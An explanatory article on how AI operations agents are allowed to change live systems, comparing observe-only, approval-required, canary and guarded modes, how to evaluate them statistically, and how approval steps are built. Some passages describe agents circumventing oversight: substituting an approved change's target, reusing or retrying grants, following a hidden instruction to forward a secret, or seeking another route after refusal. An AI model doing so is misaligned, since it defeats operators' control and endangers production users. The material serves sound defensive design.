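# Human approval and automatic execution for AI agents that change live systems: execution modes and experiment design

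## AI agents on live systems and four ways to let them act

A production system is a live computer system that real users depend on, such as the website that takes a shop's orders or the database behind a bank's app. Most teams also keep test copies, where an engineer can try a change and discard the result. Operations staff, called site reliability engineers at many technology companies, look after the production system. When it slows down or breaks, engineers call this an incident, and whoever is on call has to find the cause and stop the harm.

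Operations agents, which are programs built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), now do parts of that job. An agent can query a live system, use the results to choose its next query and, if its owners allow it, change the system. Microsoft reports more than 1,300 such agents running across its own services and over 35,000 incidents mitigated.

The work has five steps: detect a problem, investigate it, propose a change, act, and verify that the change helped. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a run that covered only the first three steps and took under five minutes. An alarm went off because a service was returning too many errors. The agent tested several explanations and concluded that the cause was a database rejecting writes after a recent code deployment. It then posted the diagnosis to the team's chat and proposed either adding database capacity or reverting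 the code.

Verifying matters because a command can succeed while the service stays broken. In their survey of the field, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) count an incident as over only when the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

### What a wrong change costs

If an agent makes a wrong change to a test copy of a system, engineers usually lose little more than the time it takes to rebuild the copy. The same change to a production system can immediately stop customers from paying. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI in operations, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues stress that an agent's mistake can spread faster and further than a human operator's. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much of a system a wrong action could damage.

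The blast radius of an action also depends on its timing. Google's engineers give the example of draining a cell, which means removing one group of servers from the pool that receives traffic. The risk may be low under normal conditions but can be high during a regional peak, presumably because the remaining servers have little spare capacity. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 survey, makes the same point about agents that can restart or reconfigure systems, saying that the failure to worry about is now a "wrong change at the wrong time" rather than a wrong answer.

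Acting on a live system also alters the evidence of what went wrong. A restart, for instance, clears memory that an engineer might have wanted to inspect, so a hasty first fix can make the cause harder to find.

Four terms describe common ways to limit the damage. A rollback returns a system to its state before a change, typically by restoring the previous version of a program. A dry run computes what a change would do without making it, and Google requires every system that its agents may operate to support one. A canary is a small part of a system that receives a change before the rest, so that problems appear there first. A guard is an automatic check outside the agent that can allow, block or redirect an action.

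None of these makes mistakes as easy to undo on a live system as on a test copy. If dozens of other changes have gone in since the bad one, a rollback may also remove bug fixes and security patches. Some actions cannot be undone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) contrasts an agent that commits code to a repository, where an engineer can restore the old version, with one that sends control commands to a chemical process.

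### One rollback in four modes

Suppose an online shop releases version 42 of its checkout service at two in the afternoon. (This example is simplified from one by Zhao and colleagues.) The new version keeps objects in memory and never clears them. As memory fills, the program pauses more often to free space, payments slow down, and the software that calls checkout starts to retry its requests, which adds traffic to the already slow service. By three o'clock an alarm goes off. An agent finds that memory use began to climb right after the release and proposes rolling checkout back to version 41. A restart would help for about an hour, but the faulty version would still be running.

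A proposal here means the exact change, including its target and parameters. "Undo the bad release" is too vague to qualify. The execution mode is the rule that determines whether and how a proposal runs.

In **observe-only mode**, the agent reads live data and records what it would do, such as "checkout, 42 to 41", but changes nothing. The on-call engineer handles the incident as usual. The team may hide the agent's note from the engineer or show it as advice. This choice matters because advice can change what the engineer does next. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog describes an agent for its Container Apps service that only suggests fixes and asks for the user's approval even before it reads anything.

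In **approval-required mode**, the agent prepares the change, and a person, the approver, must accept it before it runs. If the engineer accepts the proposed rollback, the agent rolls checkout back and checks whether payments have sped up. The drawback is delay. In an example from Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a memory alarm fires at 3:47 in the morning. The agent investigates, posts its evidence with a proposed restart, and waits until someone approves it.

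In **canary-automatic mode**, the agent acts without approval on a small part of the system, with automatic comparison and rollback. It might install version 41 on one checkout server in twenty while software compares that server's response times and errors with the others'. If the server does worse, the software reverses the change by reinstalling the suspect version 42. If it does better, the team's rules determine whether the change may spread or a person takes over. A short comparison could be misleading for this fault, because installing version 41 also restarts the program and empties its memory, so the server would look healthier for a while even if version 41 had the same defect.

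In **guarded automatic mode**, also called fully guarded execution, the agent acts without approval across its whole scope, but every action must pass automatic checks, called guards. For example, if the agent asks to roll back all the checkout servers at once, guards might check whether version 41 still works with the current database, whether another deployment is under way, and whether a dry run touches anything besides checkout. If a check fails, the guard blocks the rollback or sends it to a person.

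Canary-automatic mode limits where an agent can act without approval, and guarded automatic mode limits which actions it can take. A team can use both, and many authors don't separate them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, count canaries among the minimum safeguards for any agent that acts without case-by-case approval.

A team can use different modes for different actions and environments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes such a scheme for agents that run on Kubernetes, a server-management system. The agent may read anywhere without asking. It may make changes freely in development, must notify people of changes in staging (the last test copy before release), and needs approval for changes in production. Deletions need approval even in development, and the agent cannot delete anything in production.

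### Who decides, and what the credentials allow

The execution mode determines who decides whether an action runs. What the agent can do also depends on its permissions, which are the operations and resources its credentials give it access to. An agent in guarded automatic mode with read-only credentials cannot roll back anything, whereas an agent in approval-required mode may hold credentials for a company's entire infrastructure, so that a bad proposal could affect all of it after a single click.

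Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's operations agent for its Azure cloud, handles access and approval separately. A new agent can read but not write until someone assigns it a role with more access, which can cover one resource, a group of them or a whole subscription. Microsoft's *Run modes* says that if an agent in autonomous mode tries a change that its credentials don't cover, it stops and asks for temporary access on behalf of a user. An agent that needs no approval may therefore still have to wait for a person. If an authorized administrator agrees, the agent runs the command with that administrator's credentials, so the administrator provides both access and approval. Microsoft's *User roles* treats who may request or approve actions as a further layer, separate from both.

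Amazon's equivalent, AWS Ops Agent, can change customers' systems only under several conditions. The agent, until recently called DevOps Agent, gained this ability in August 2026. According to AWS's *What's new*, read-only actions are available from the start, but a customer has to switch on the ones that create or modify resources. An operator must then approve each change. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the agent with AWS's ready-made role, which allows nearly everything except operations on identities and credentials. AWS treats that role as the upper limit on what the agent can be permitted to do. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials for that operation alone, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains.

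Takayama first broke a database connection by deleting a firewall rule. The agent found the fault and planned to restore the rule. The role allowed the operation and Takayama had approved it, but it never ran because it wasn't on AWS's list. In a second test, with a fault in a network route, Takayama approved the fix, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. The agent can't delete resources, even if the role permits it and the operator approves.

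Someone who knows that an agent ran in approval-required mode therefore still needs to know its permissions to work out the worst it could have done. Capability is a separate matter. Zheng and colleagues rate what an agent is technically able to do on one scale and what its organization authorizes it to do on another, so a very capable agent can have a junior employee's authority.

### How Azure and Google divide the modes

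Azure SRE Agent has ReadOnly, Review and Autonomous modes, but Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a newer edition of the same guidance, lists only Review and Autonomous. Users choose between those two for each incident response plan and scheduled task.

Review mode resembles approval-required mode but covers only infrastructure operations, meaning Azure commands and changes to Kubernetes, which it presents with Approve and Deny buttons. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval. In the checkout case, the agent would have to wait for a person to approve the rollback but could send a message announcing a payment outage immediately.

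Teams can add rules to close the gap, but rules can also create new ones. Under Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, an "allow" rule lets a tool run immediately even in Review mode, and any user may add one for a single conversation unless an administrator's "deny" rule forbids that tool. An "ask" rule makes the agent pause in Review mode but not in Autonomous mode, where the system approves the action automatically. It seems fair to treat Review mode as a default and to check the rules before concluding that a person saw every change.

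The defaults also need checking. Microsoft recommends starting with Review for production incidents, but incident response plans now default to Autonomous. In an earlier version of Microsoft's guidance, they defaulted to Review, and a global setting limited what any plan could do. Two teams that kept the default settings some months apart may well have run their agents in different modes.

Google's site reliability engineers rate automation from L0 to L4 by which parts of the work it does. At L0, people investigate, approve and carry out every change. At L1, the agent investigates and offers a hypothesis, but a person approves the fix and makes it by hand. At L2, the agent can make the change once a person has approved it. At L3, it needs no approval for bounded actions in specific, well-defined situations. At L4, the agent also plans a series of actions, watches their effects, and tries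 something else or rolls back if they fail.

An agent's level can depend on the task. Papapanagiotou and colleagues place AI Operator, Google's first responder to production alerts, at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. A separate gateway checks its actions before they run. Another Google system, AI Alert, is read-only and has about two minutes to gather context before an alert reaches a person.

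| Mode | Who decides on the checkout rollback | Azure SRE Agent | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | The on-call engineer; the agent changes nothing | ReadOnly | L1 |
| Approval-required | The approver | Review, for infrastructure operations | L2 |
| Canary-automatic | The agent, on a small part of the system | No run mode of its own | No level of its own; L3 is nearest |
| Guarded automatic | The agent, if the guards let the action pass | Autonomous, given sufficient guards | L3, and L4 for longer sequences |

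The match is only approximate in places. Google's L3 restricts an agent to certain kinds of situation rather than to, say, one server in twenty. Azure's Autonomous mode has some built-in guards. The agent cannot run delete commands or touch the store that holds passwords and keys, and it respects locks that administrators place on resources. None of these guards would prevent a rollback to the wrong version of checkout, so whether Autonomous mode counts as "guarded" depends on what else a team has added.

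The four mode names are descriptive, and neither they nor the numbered levels that others use are an industry standard. Zhao and colleagues also use a scale from L0 to L4, but they place an agent that acts after approval at L3, while Google places it at L2. Their own L2 is an agent that investigates with read-only access. Zheng and colleagues use a scale from A1 to A5 and put approved actions at A3, along with some unapproved actions that people can reverse or whose harm they can limit. Anyone reading the research therefore needs to know which scale it uses. When Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, 14 only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two could make changes on their own within narrow limits. None were at their L3, where Azure's Review mode and AWS's approved actions would fall.

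## What an experiment in each mode can and cannot show

An agent's execution mode also determines what its owners can learn from its record. Suppose that in the checkout incident the agent rolls the service back to version 41 at 3:10 pm, and by 3:20 payments are fast again. The rollback may well have fixed them, but the afternoon rush may also have ended around then, and a restart would have appeared to work just as well for an hour. To find out what the rollback achieved, someone would have to observe the same incident without it.

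Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Let Y(rollback) be 1 if checkout recovers within half an hour of a rollback and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y(wait) be the same for doing nothing in the same incident. The effect of the rollback is Y(rollback) − Y(wait), but the team sees only one of the two terms, and the other is the counterfactual. Engineers can inject the same fault twice into a test copy and respond differently each time, but in a production system the traffic and data have changed by the next incident.

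Experimenters get around this by comparing groups of incidents. If a random draw decides which incidents the agent handles, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference between their recovery rates estimates the average effect of using the agent. Without a random draw, that difference also reflects whatever guided the choice, such as how easy the incident looked.

Replaying past cases helps only partly. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that researchers can run an AI system on past cases to see what it would have decided, but they can't have a person decide a past case again as if for the first time. Even for the AI system, they can see the consequences of a decision only where someone made the same choice at the time.

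### What each mode measures

An observe-only experiment directly measures how often the agent agrees with people. Suppose an agent watches 100 incidents, and in 70 of them its recorded fix matches what the engineer did. If the engineer's fix worked in 63 of those 70, the agent's would presumably have worked too, provided it came at about the same time. The other 30 are the only incidents in which the agent could have done better or worse than the engineers, and nobody knows how its fixes would have turned out. Its success rate therefore lies between 63% (if all 30 fail) and 93% (if all 30 work). Watching more incidents won't narrow that range if the agent and the engineers keep disagreeing at the same rate.

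D'Amour met the same difficulty while advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the software would have approved, because those loans were never made.

Showing people the advice can also easily inflate agreement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrestees had to deposit cash bail. A scoring system produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset. Across about 1,900 hearings, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when it was hidden and 75.5% of the time when it was visible, but the judge's error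 rate did not improve. A team that shows its engineers an agent's notes could see agreement rise in the same way and conclude that the agent was getting better.

In approval-required mode, the results reflect the combined effect of the agent, the approver and the approval delay. A correct proposal that waits forty minutes for approval will look like a slow fix. Engineers often judge a response by its time to mitigate, the time from the start of an incident until it stops harming users. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* cautions that studies with a human approver may stop timing once a plan is approved, before anyone has carried it out or service has returned. Separate timestamps for the proposal, approval, change and recovery would show how long each stage took, but not how the agent would perform with a different approver.

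Canary-automatic mode comes closest to showing both potential outcomes, because some servers receive the change while similar servers, under the same traffic at the same time, don't. If software picks the servers at random, the difference between the groups estimates the change's effect within the chosen part of the system. Extending that estimate to the whole system requires further assumptions. One, which D'Amour calls no interference, is that a decision about one unit doesn't affect the others. Checkout servers that share a database could easily violate it. If the rolled-back server stops flooding the database with retries, the other nineteen also speed up, and the comparison understates the benefit.

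A canary isn't always the cautious choice. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that modify themselves, recommends a canary for an agent that only reads and summarizes. For an agent that can alter records or trigger outside processes, it suggests that observing or asking for approval may be better, because restoring the old configuration doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere.

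An experiment in guarded automatic mode measures the agent and its guards together, on the incidents they handle. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a system, which repairs network faults at a major cloud provider. Malik reports that it resolves over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, that resolution times fell from hours to minutes, and that there were no critical incidents. But one of its agents first decides whether an incident is within the system's abilities, and the guards pass actions with too large a blast radius to people. People therefore get the harder incidents and would look slower even if the agents were no better. A hundredfold speed-up is probably too large for this difference in difficulty alone to explain, but Malik gives neither the number of incidents nor a controlled comparison, so the paper doesn't show how much of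 the speed-up is due to the agents.

Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how many incidents were eligible as well as how many the agent attempted. If 1,000 incidents were eligible and the agent attempted 100 and fixed 90, it fixed 90% of those it attempted but 9% of those eligible.

| Mode | What the results estimate | Main bias | Exposure to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | How often the agent and the engineers choose the same action | No outcome for the agent's choice where they disagree; visible advice raises agreement | None from the agent's own changes, though bad advice can mislead |
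| Approval-required | Success of agent, approver and delay together | Selection by the approver | Any wrong change that the approver accepts; longer outages during the wait |
| Canary-automatic | Effect of the change within the chosen part | The part may not resemble the whole, and effects can spill over | Mostly the chosen part, plus anything a rollback can't reverse |
| Guarded automatic | Success of agent and guards on the incidents they handle | Hard incidents go to people | The agent's whole scope, for errors the guards miss |

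### Selection by the approver

Approvers slow an agent down and also decide which of its proposals will have a result. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals. In 120 of them, the evidence clearly points to one cause, and 90% of these would succeed if they ran. The other 80 are ambiguous, and 40% would succeed. Automatic execution would therefore fix 108 + 32 = 140 incidents, a success rate of 70%.

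Now suppose approvers accept 110 of the clear proposals and 20 of the ambiguous ones, and the accepted proposals are typical of their groups. Then 99 clear and 8 ambiguous proposals succeed, and the team's dashboard shows 107 successes in 130 runs, or 82%.

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Would succeed if all ran | 108 | 32 | 140 (70%) |
| Approved | 110 | 20 | 130 |
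| Approved and successful | 99 | 8 | 107 (82%) |
| Weight for each approved proposal | 120/110 ≈ 1.09 | 80/20 = 4 | |
| Successes after weighting | 108 | 32 | 140 (70%) |

The 82% success rate is correct for the changes that approvers let through. If a team mistook it for the agent's own success rate and switched off approval for that reason, failed changes would rise from 23 to 60. In this example, the approvers stopped 37 changes that would have failed and 33 that would have worked.

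Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that anyone who trains or tests a model on such data sees outcomes only for cases that a person expected to go well, rather than for cases in general.

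Inverse weighting can correct the figure. Each approved proposal counts for itself and for the refused proposals like it, so its weight is one divided by the approval rate in its group. Approvers accepted a quarter of the ambiguous proposals, so each accepted one counts four times, and the 8 successes among them become 32. The same method raises the 99 successes among the clear proposals to 108, and the total returns to 140 out of 200. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) traces the method to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

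The match is exact only because the example assumes that successes occur in the expected proportions. With real data, the 20 ambiguous outcomes would vary by chance, and the weighting would multiply that variation by four. A 95% interval for the estimate would run from roughly 61% to 79%, wide enough to matter to a team deciding whether to remove the approver.

Low approval rates make this much worse. If approvers had accepted only 2 of the 80 ambiguous proposals, each of the 2 would count 40 times. Even if the clear group were estimated perfectly, the overall estimate would be 54%, 74% or 94%, depending on whether neither, one or both happened to succeed.

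Inverse weighting fails in two situations. One is when approvers refuse proposals for a reason that nobody recorded. Suppose they have heard that a database migration is under way, and they accept only the ambiguous proposals that don't touch that database. Sixteen of the 20 they accept might then succeed instead of 8. Weighting turns those 16 into 64 and gives an overall success rate of 86%, when the true rate is still 70%. The error would not be detectable from the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates only on the assumption that the recorded information accounts for the selection. It gives a range if the decision-maker may have seen information that wasn't recorded.

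The other is that approvers never accept a certain group of proposals. If they had refused all 80 ambiguous proposals, there would be no outcomes to weight, and the agent's success rate could be anything from 54% to 94%. A longer log doesn't help if it has the same gap. *Beyond IPS* (2026) finds the same limit in advertising, where part of the possible error comes from ads that the old system never showed, and collecting more data from that system doesn't reduce it. The paper recommends trusting the log where it covers what the new system would do and running a live randomized test where it doesn't.

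*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) emphasizes that when the log is limited, the probabilities behind the logged choices greatly affect the quality of the estimate. Before they start, teams could ask approvers to accept more of the ambiguous proposals whose failure would do little harm, and to record which ones those were.

Another option is to use differences between approvers. *The Selective Labels Problem* does this with a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. An approver who accepts nearly everything leaves few outcomes unseen, so that approver's record provides the best evidence of how the agent performs alone. The comparison is valid only if lenient and strict approvers receive similar proposals, which would not happen if the rota gave the most experienced engineer all the hard incidents.

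Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomize whether the person sees the AI's recommendation. This works even where the law or company policy requires a human decision, and it doesn't depend on anyone recording their reasons. It measures the difference in error rates between people with the AI and people without it. No group in the experiment has the AI deciding alone, so the method gives only a range for the AI's own error rate, though the range can be narrow enough to be useful. In Wisconsin, the range was narrow enough to conclude that the scoring system alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes.

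The method assumes that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. That seems reasonable for bail, where an arrestee needn't know whether the judge saw a score. It's less plausible in operations, where an agent's note can lead an engineer to the same rollback half an hour sooner, which reduces the harm to customers without changing the decision. A team could treat "rollback by 3:10" and "rollback by 3:40" as different decisions, but it would then have fewer incidents of each kind to compare.

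### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Success rates of 70% or 82% are easier to estimate than the risk of a serious outage, which may never have happened during the experiment. Surgeons have the same problem with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains to them the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley proposed for this problem in 1983. Under this rule, if no harm occurs in n independent runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk per run is about 3/n.

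If each run has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with n harmless runs, allowing a 5% chance of error, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good above 30 runs and tolerable at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact value is 14%.

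Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

If none of the 130 approved changes in the earlier example had caused a serious accident, the risk could still be as high as 2.3% per change, or about one accident in 43 changes. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 harmless runs, over which an agent with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 would cause three accidents on average. A team can therefore rule out rare harm only by giving it thousands of chances to occur. Observe-only mode provides no such chances, so even months of observation put no limit on the risk of letting the agent act.

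The runs must also be independent. Forty identical restarts during one regional failure are closer to one run than to forty, because whatever makes one of them safe or unsafe probably applies to all. A new model or set of tools arguably restarts the count. The limit also covers only the kind of change that ran, so the results of the 130 approved changes are weak evidence about the 70 others, which approvers may have refused because they looked dangerous.

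*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends reporting rare events with the number of exposures and a conservative interval instead of claiming zero risk. Malik, for example, reports "zero critical incidents" but doesn't say how many runs there were. The number matters because zero incidents in 300 independent runs would be compatible with a risk of 1 in 100 per run, while zero in 30,000 would be compatible with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

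### How strong the published evidence is

In their November 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues grade studies of operations agents by the strongest test that each one reports.

| Grade | Setting | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested design | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | Benchmarks, including deliberately injected faults | Which system is more accurate, but not how it copes with faults that arise naturally |
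| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | Performance on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | Deployment, observe-only trial or user study | That people use the system, but not that outcomes improved |
| E4 | Canary or other production comparison, planned in advance, that measures recovery and side effects | An effect on outcomes |

Deployment alone rates only an E3. An agent that has run for two years stays at E3 unless someone also compared its incidents with others, whether it runs in approval-required mode or guarded automatic mode and however many changes it has made. A grade also applies only to the component that the researchers tested. RCACopilot, a Microsoft system, collects diagnostic data and then has a language model name the likely cause. The data collector had been in production for longer than the language model, but its track record is not evidence of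 how accurate the model's diagnoses are.

The survey also arranges tests on an evaluation ladder, from static data through replay, sandboxes and observe-only operation on live incidents to a canary in production. Researchers may not claim more than the highest rung they reached supports. The ladder puts sandboxes above replay, whereas the grades put them below it, at E1. Both orders are defensible, because replay uses real incidents but can't show what an action would have done, while a sandbox shows what an action does, but to an invented fault.

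By these standards, there is little evidence about agents that can change live systems. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, twelve have some E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. Only two of the 22 can make changes, and neither has a controlled production result. One of them, Nissist, follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps that its software supports and leaving the rest to the on-call engineer. Its main evidence is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, has run only on interactive benchmarks, which puts it at E1. The only E4 result in the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed comes from Narya, an older system that chooses among a few preventive actions for virtual machines and does not use a language model.

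Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to risk, because testing an agent's changes in production exposes users to the errors that the test is meant to measure. Narya could be tested this way because it had few possible actions.

A separate audit in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* reaches a similar conclusion with different counts. Of the 13 systems it classifies, one only summarizes and retrieves, seven investigate with tools, and five have limited ability to propose or make changes. Four of those five had been tested only in controlled settings such as sandboxes. None of the 13 had been tested on the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

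The difference between two systems and five seems to come mostly from how each survey classifies systems. Zhao and colleagues count a system that writes repair scripts as an adviser, because its evaluation tested the scripts but not their use in production. The other survey counts systems that draft changes or run repair scripts in a test environment as having limited write access.

Both searches ended in August 2026 and covered published research, not every system in use. Zhao and colleagues excluded claims that appeared only in marketing, and the other survey notes that companies describe some of their internal systems only in engineering reports or not at all. Controlled results may therefore exist that neither search could find. Usage figures can't replace such results. Microsoft's total of 35,000 mitigated incidents is evidence that agents are doing a great deal of work, but without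 a comparison we can't tell how many of those incidents engineers would have fixed just as quickly.

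## How an approval step is built

In approval-required mode, an experiment's results depend partly on what happens between an agent's proposal and the change. Before the on-call engineer clicks "Approve" on the checkout rollback, software should lock the exact change, attach the evidence and confirm that the engineer is authorized to decide. After the click, it has to record the decision, confirm that checkout hasn't changed in the meantime, run the rollback only once, verify that payments have recovered and store the record. An error at any of these steps can cause a change that nobody approved, or a failure that looks like the agent's fault.

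### From proposal to decision

Freezing a proposal means saving the exact change in a form that the agent can't edit afterwards. For checkout, that includes the operation, the service, the two version numbers and any other parameters. *Earning the Right to Act*, from the online legal services company LegalZoom, describes a strict way to do this for an agent that corrects the company's customer records. The agent can propose a change but has no tool for making it, and a separate program applies the change after approval.

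The next part of an approval step is the evidence. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, builds an approval step in its guide *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* for a different checkout fault, an outdated price cache on one server. The guide recommends that each request state the decision to make, the supporting evidence, the target and parameters, the expected effect and blast radius, and the consequence of refusing or doing nothing. If the approver has to type in the server's name, the proposal was too vague. Evidence appears to make a large difference. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with the most informative one.

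A dry run adds a preview of the change. For the rollback, it could list every server that would receive version 41, and an engineer who saw a payment database on that list would know to refuse. The preview is useful only if software computes it from the frozen proposal, because the agent's description of the change might be wrong.

The request then has to reach someone entitled to decide. LegalZoom counts an approval only if a member of an authorized group gives it in the same Slack thread as the proposal. A stricter version also requires the approver and the proposer to be different people. That is hard to arrange on a small on-call rota, so LegalZoom makes this requirement configurable.

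An approved action still requires permission, as Takayama found with AWS's agent. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) applies the same rule to attacks. If a hidden instruction tells an agent to forward a secret and the user accepts the confirmation prompt, the transfer should still fail unless the user's permissions cover that destination.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the decision in a receipt with seven fields: who approved, the action, the target, the version, the scope, the time of issue and whether anyone has used the receipt. The team works at MewDesign, a commercial AI design product, where coding agents prepare changes and people approve them in written comments. In one case, the software rejected a reply that contained the approval phrase plus extra text. A reply in the exact format arrived two hours later, a delay that approval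 buttons would avoid.

If the approver refuses, Elastic's workflow stores the decision and any notes, and runs nothing. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) also returns the approver's reasons to the agent, which could help it make a better proposal but could also prompt it to look for another way to make the same change. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models on 100 simulated retail cases each, running every case once with approval and once with refusal. None of the models carried out a refused action, although with 100 cases each model's true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Each model completed between 96 and 100 of the approved actions, so a team that counts approvals will slightly overstate how many changes its agent made.

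### Checking for changes during the wait

Suppose the engineer approves the rollback to version 41 at 3:40 pm, but a colleague released version 43 with a proper fix ten minutes earlier. The rollback would remove the fix. To prevent this, the approval has to include the version the agent saw, and software has to compare that version with the current one just before acting.

LegalZoom's program rereads the customer record after approval and rejects the change if the values differ from those the proposal expected. At MewDesign, an approval covers one exact revision of the code. Pang and colleagues describe a change that received approval at 13:52 and passed its deployment test at 14:16. At 14:59, a review produced a new revision, which invalidated the earlier approval and test results even though the new code belonged to the same change request. The software later refused to reuse automated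 checks that had run against an earlier state. This single episode shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it fails.

The check and the change also need to happen in one indivisible step. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested different checks on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation in a PostgreSQL database. When they forced another program to write between the check and the change, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. LegalZoom doesn't say whether its reread and write happen in one step.

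Deciding how strict the check should be is harder. A version check stops the action if the resource has changed at all, while a condition check stops it only if a fact that made it safe is no longer true. For checkout, those facts might be that version 42 is still running, that version 41 still works with the database and that no other deployment is under way. Both checks prevented every unsafe write under the conditions that Zheng, Long and colleagues had declared in advance. But the version check also blocked 80% of the actions that had not become less safe, while the condition check blocked none.

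That difference matters more when a person has to approve the change, because harmless changes accumulate during a forty-minute wait and a strict version check could void most approvals. But condition checks cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. When Zheng, Long and colleagues added five hazards outside the declared conditions, the condition check missed all five.

They also found that the version number should come from the software that read the resource, not from the model. Some of the small models often wrote down a different number from the one they had seen. If another change happened to bring the resource to that number, the check passed when it should have failed. This led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the software kept the number.

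An approval should expire even if the resource hasn't changed, because the reason for acting may no longer apply. A rollback that an engineer approved during the afternoon rush might be pointless, and still risky, by six in the evening. Elastic's example allows 30 minutes for the whole run, including the wait for approval.

### Running the change once

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes three ways a valid approval can still lead to a wrong change. In parameter substitution, an agent has approval to drain a test server but submits it with a production database server as the target. In concurrent reuse, two tasks submit the same approval at once, and two separate checkpoints accept it because they share no record of its use. In a retry after a lost response, the agent's request times out, so it can't tell whether the change happened and sends the request again. The retry may be harmless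 if the request was "set checkout to version 41", but if it was "add two servers" and the first attempt succeeded, the retry brings the total added to four.

KedgeFlow is a design, with a prototype, for software that stands between an agent and a live system. It uses signed grants to prevent an agent from replacing an approved change with a different one. After a proposal passes the required checks, which may include human review, a trusted service issues a grant, which is a cryptographically signed message listing the action, target, parameters, expected resource version and expiry time. A gateway holds the credentials that the agent lacks and compares every request with its grant. If the agent changes the target, the request no longer matches the grant, and if it edits the grant, the signature is no longer valid. Text such as "approved=true" in an agent's message has no effect.

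Each grant refers to a single-use allowance in a shared database, which prevents simultaneous requests from reusing the grant. Before it acts, the gateway changes the allowance from unclaimed to claimed in one indivisible operation, so only one request can succeed. A replacement grant refers to the same allowance, so it doesn't create another chance to act. MewDesign's receipts also have a field for whether they have been used, but Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a race is still possible, in which a second request reads a record before the first has updated it.

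If the response is lost, the allowance stays claimed. The gateway reports the outcome as unknown and refuses any retry. Someone then has to check the target system to find out what happened, and a new approval requires evidence that the first change did not take effect and won't take effect later. An earlier paper by He and Yu, *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), applies the same rule to reservations, where a timeout or a missing receipt can't justify a replacement. If the request never reached checkout, this rule leaves customers waiting for a rollback that the gateway won't send again.

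The last safeguard is a condition on the target's side: the target applies the change only if, for example, the resource still has the expected version. He and Yu distinguish targets that check the condition and make the change in one step from those that check shortly beforehand and those that only let someone observe the result afterwards. KedgeFlow can't make up for a target that doesn't support checking and changing in one step. It also can't recall a request that the target has already accepted, so an approver who changes their mind may be too late to stop the change.

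In the main test, 32 or 128 simultaneous attempts competed for each allowance. Across 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, exactly one attempt per allowance succeeded. By the rule of three, 82 allowances without a double claim is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 27. The database's design gives a better reason for confidence. It processes claims on an allowance one at a time, so the allowance is already taken when a second claim is processed. In another test, 32 identical calls to the gateway produced one change. In a third, the target made the change but returned an error, and the gateway refused the second call. Altered requests failed before using up an allowance.

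The tests by He and Yu ran on one computer, with a mock target and scripted stand-ins for the approval process. They did not cover crashes, real cloud services or a deployment spread over several sites. Under a deliberately permissive policy, a harmful drain received a valid grant and went ahead, because KedgeFlow can ensure that a change matches its authorization but not that the authorization was justified.

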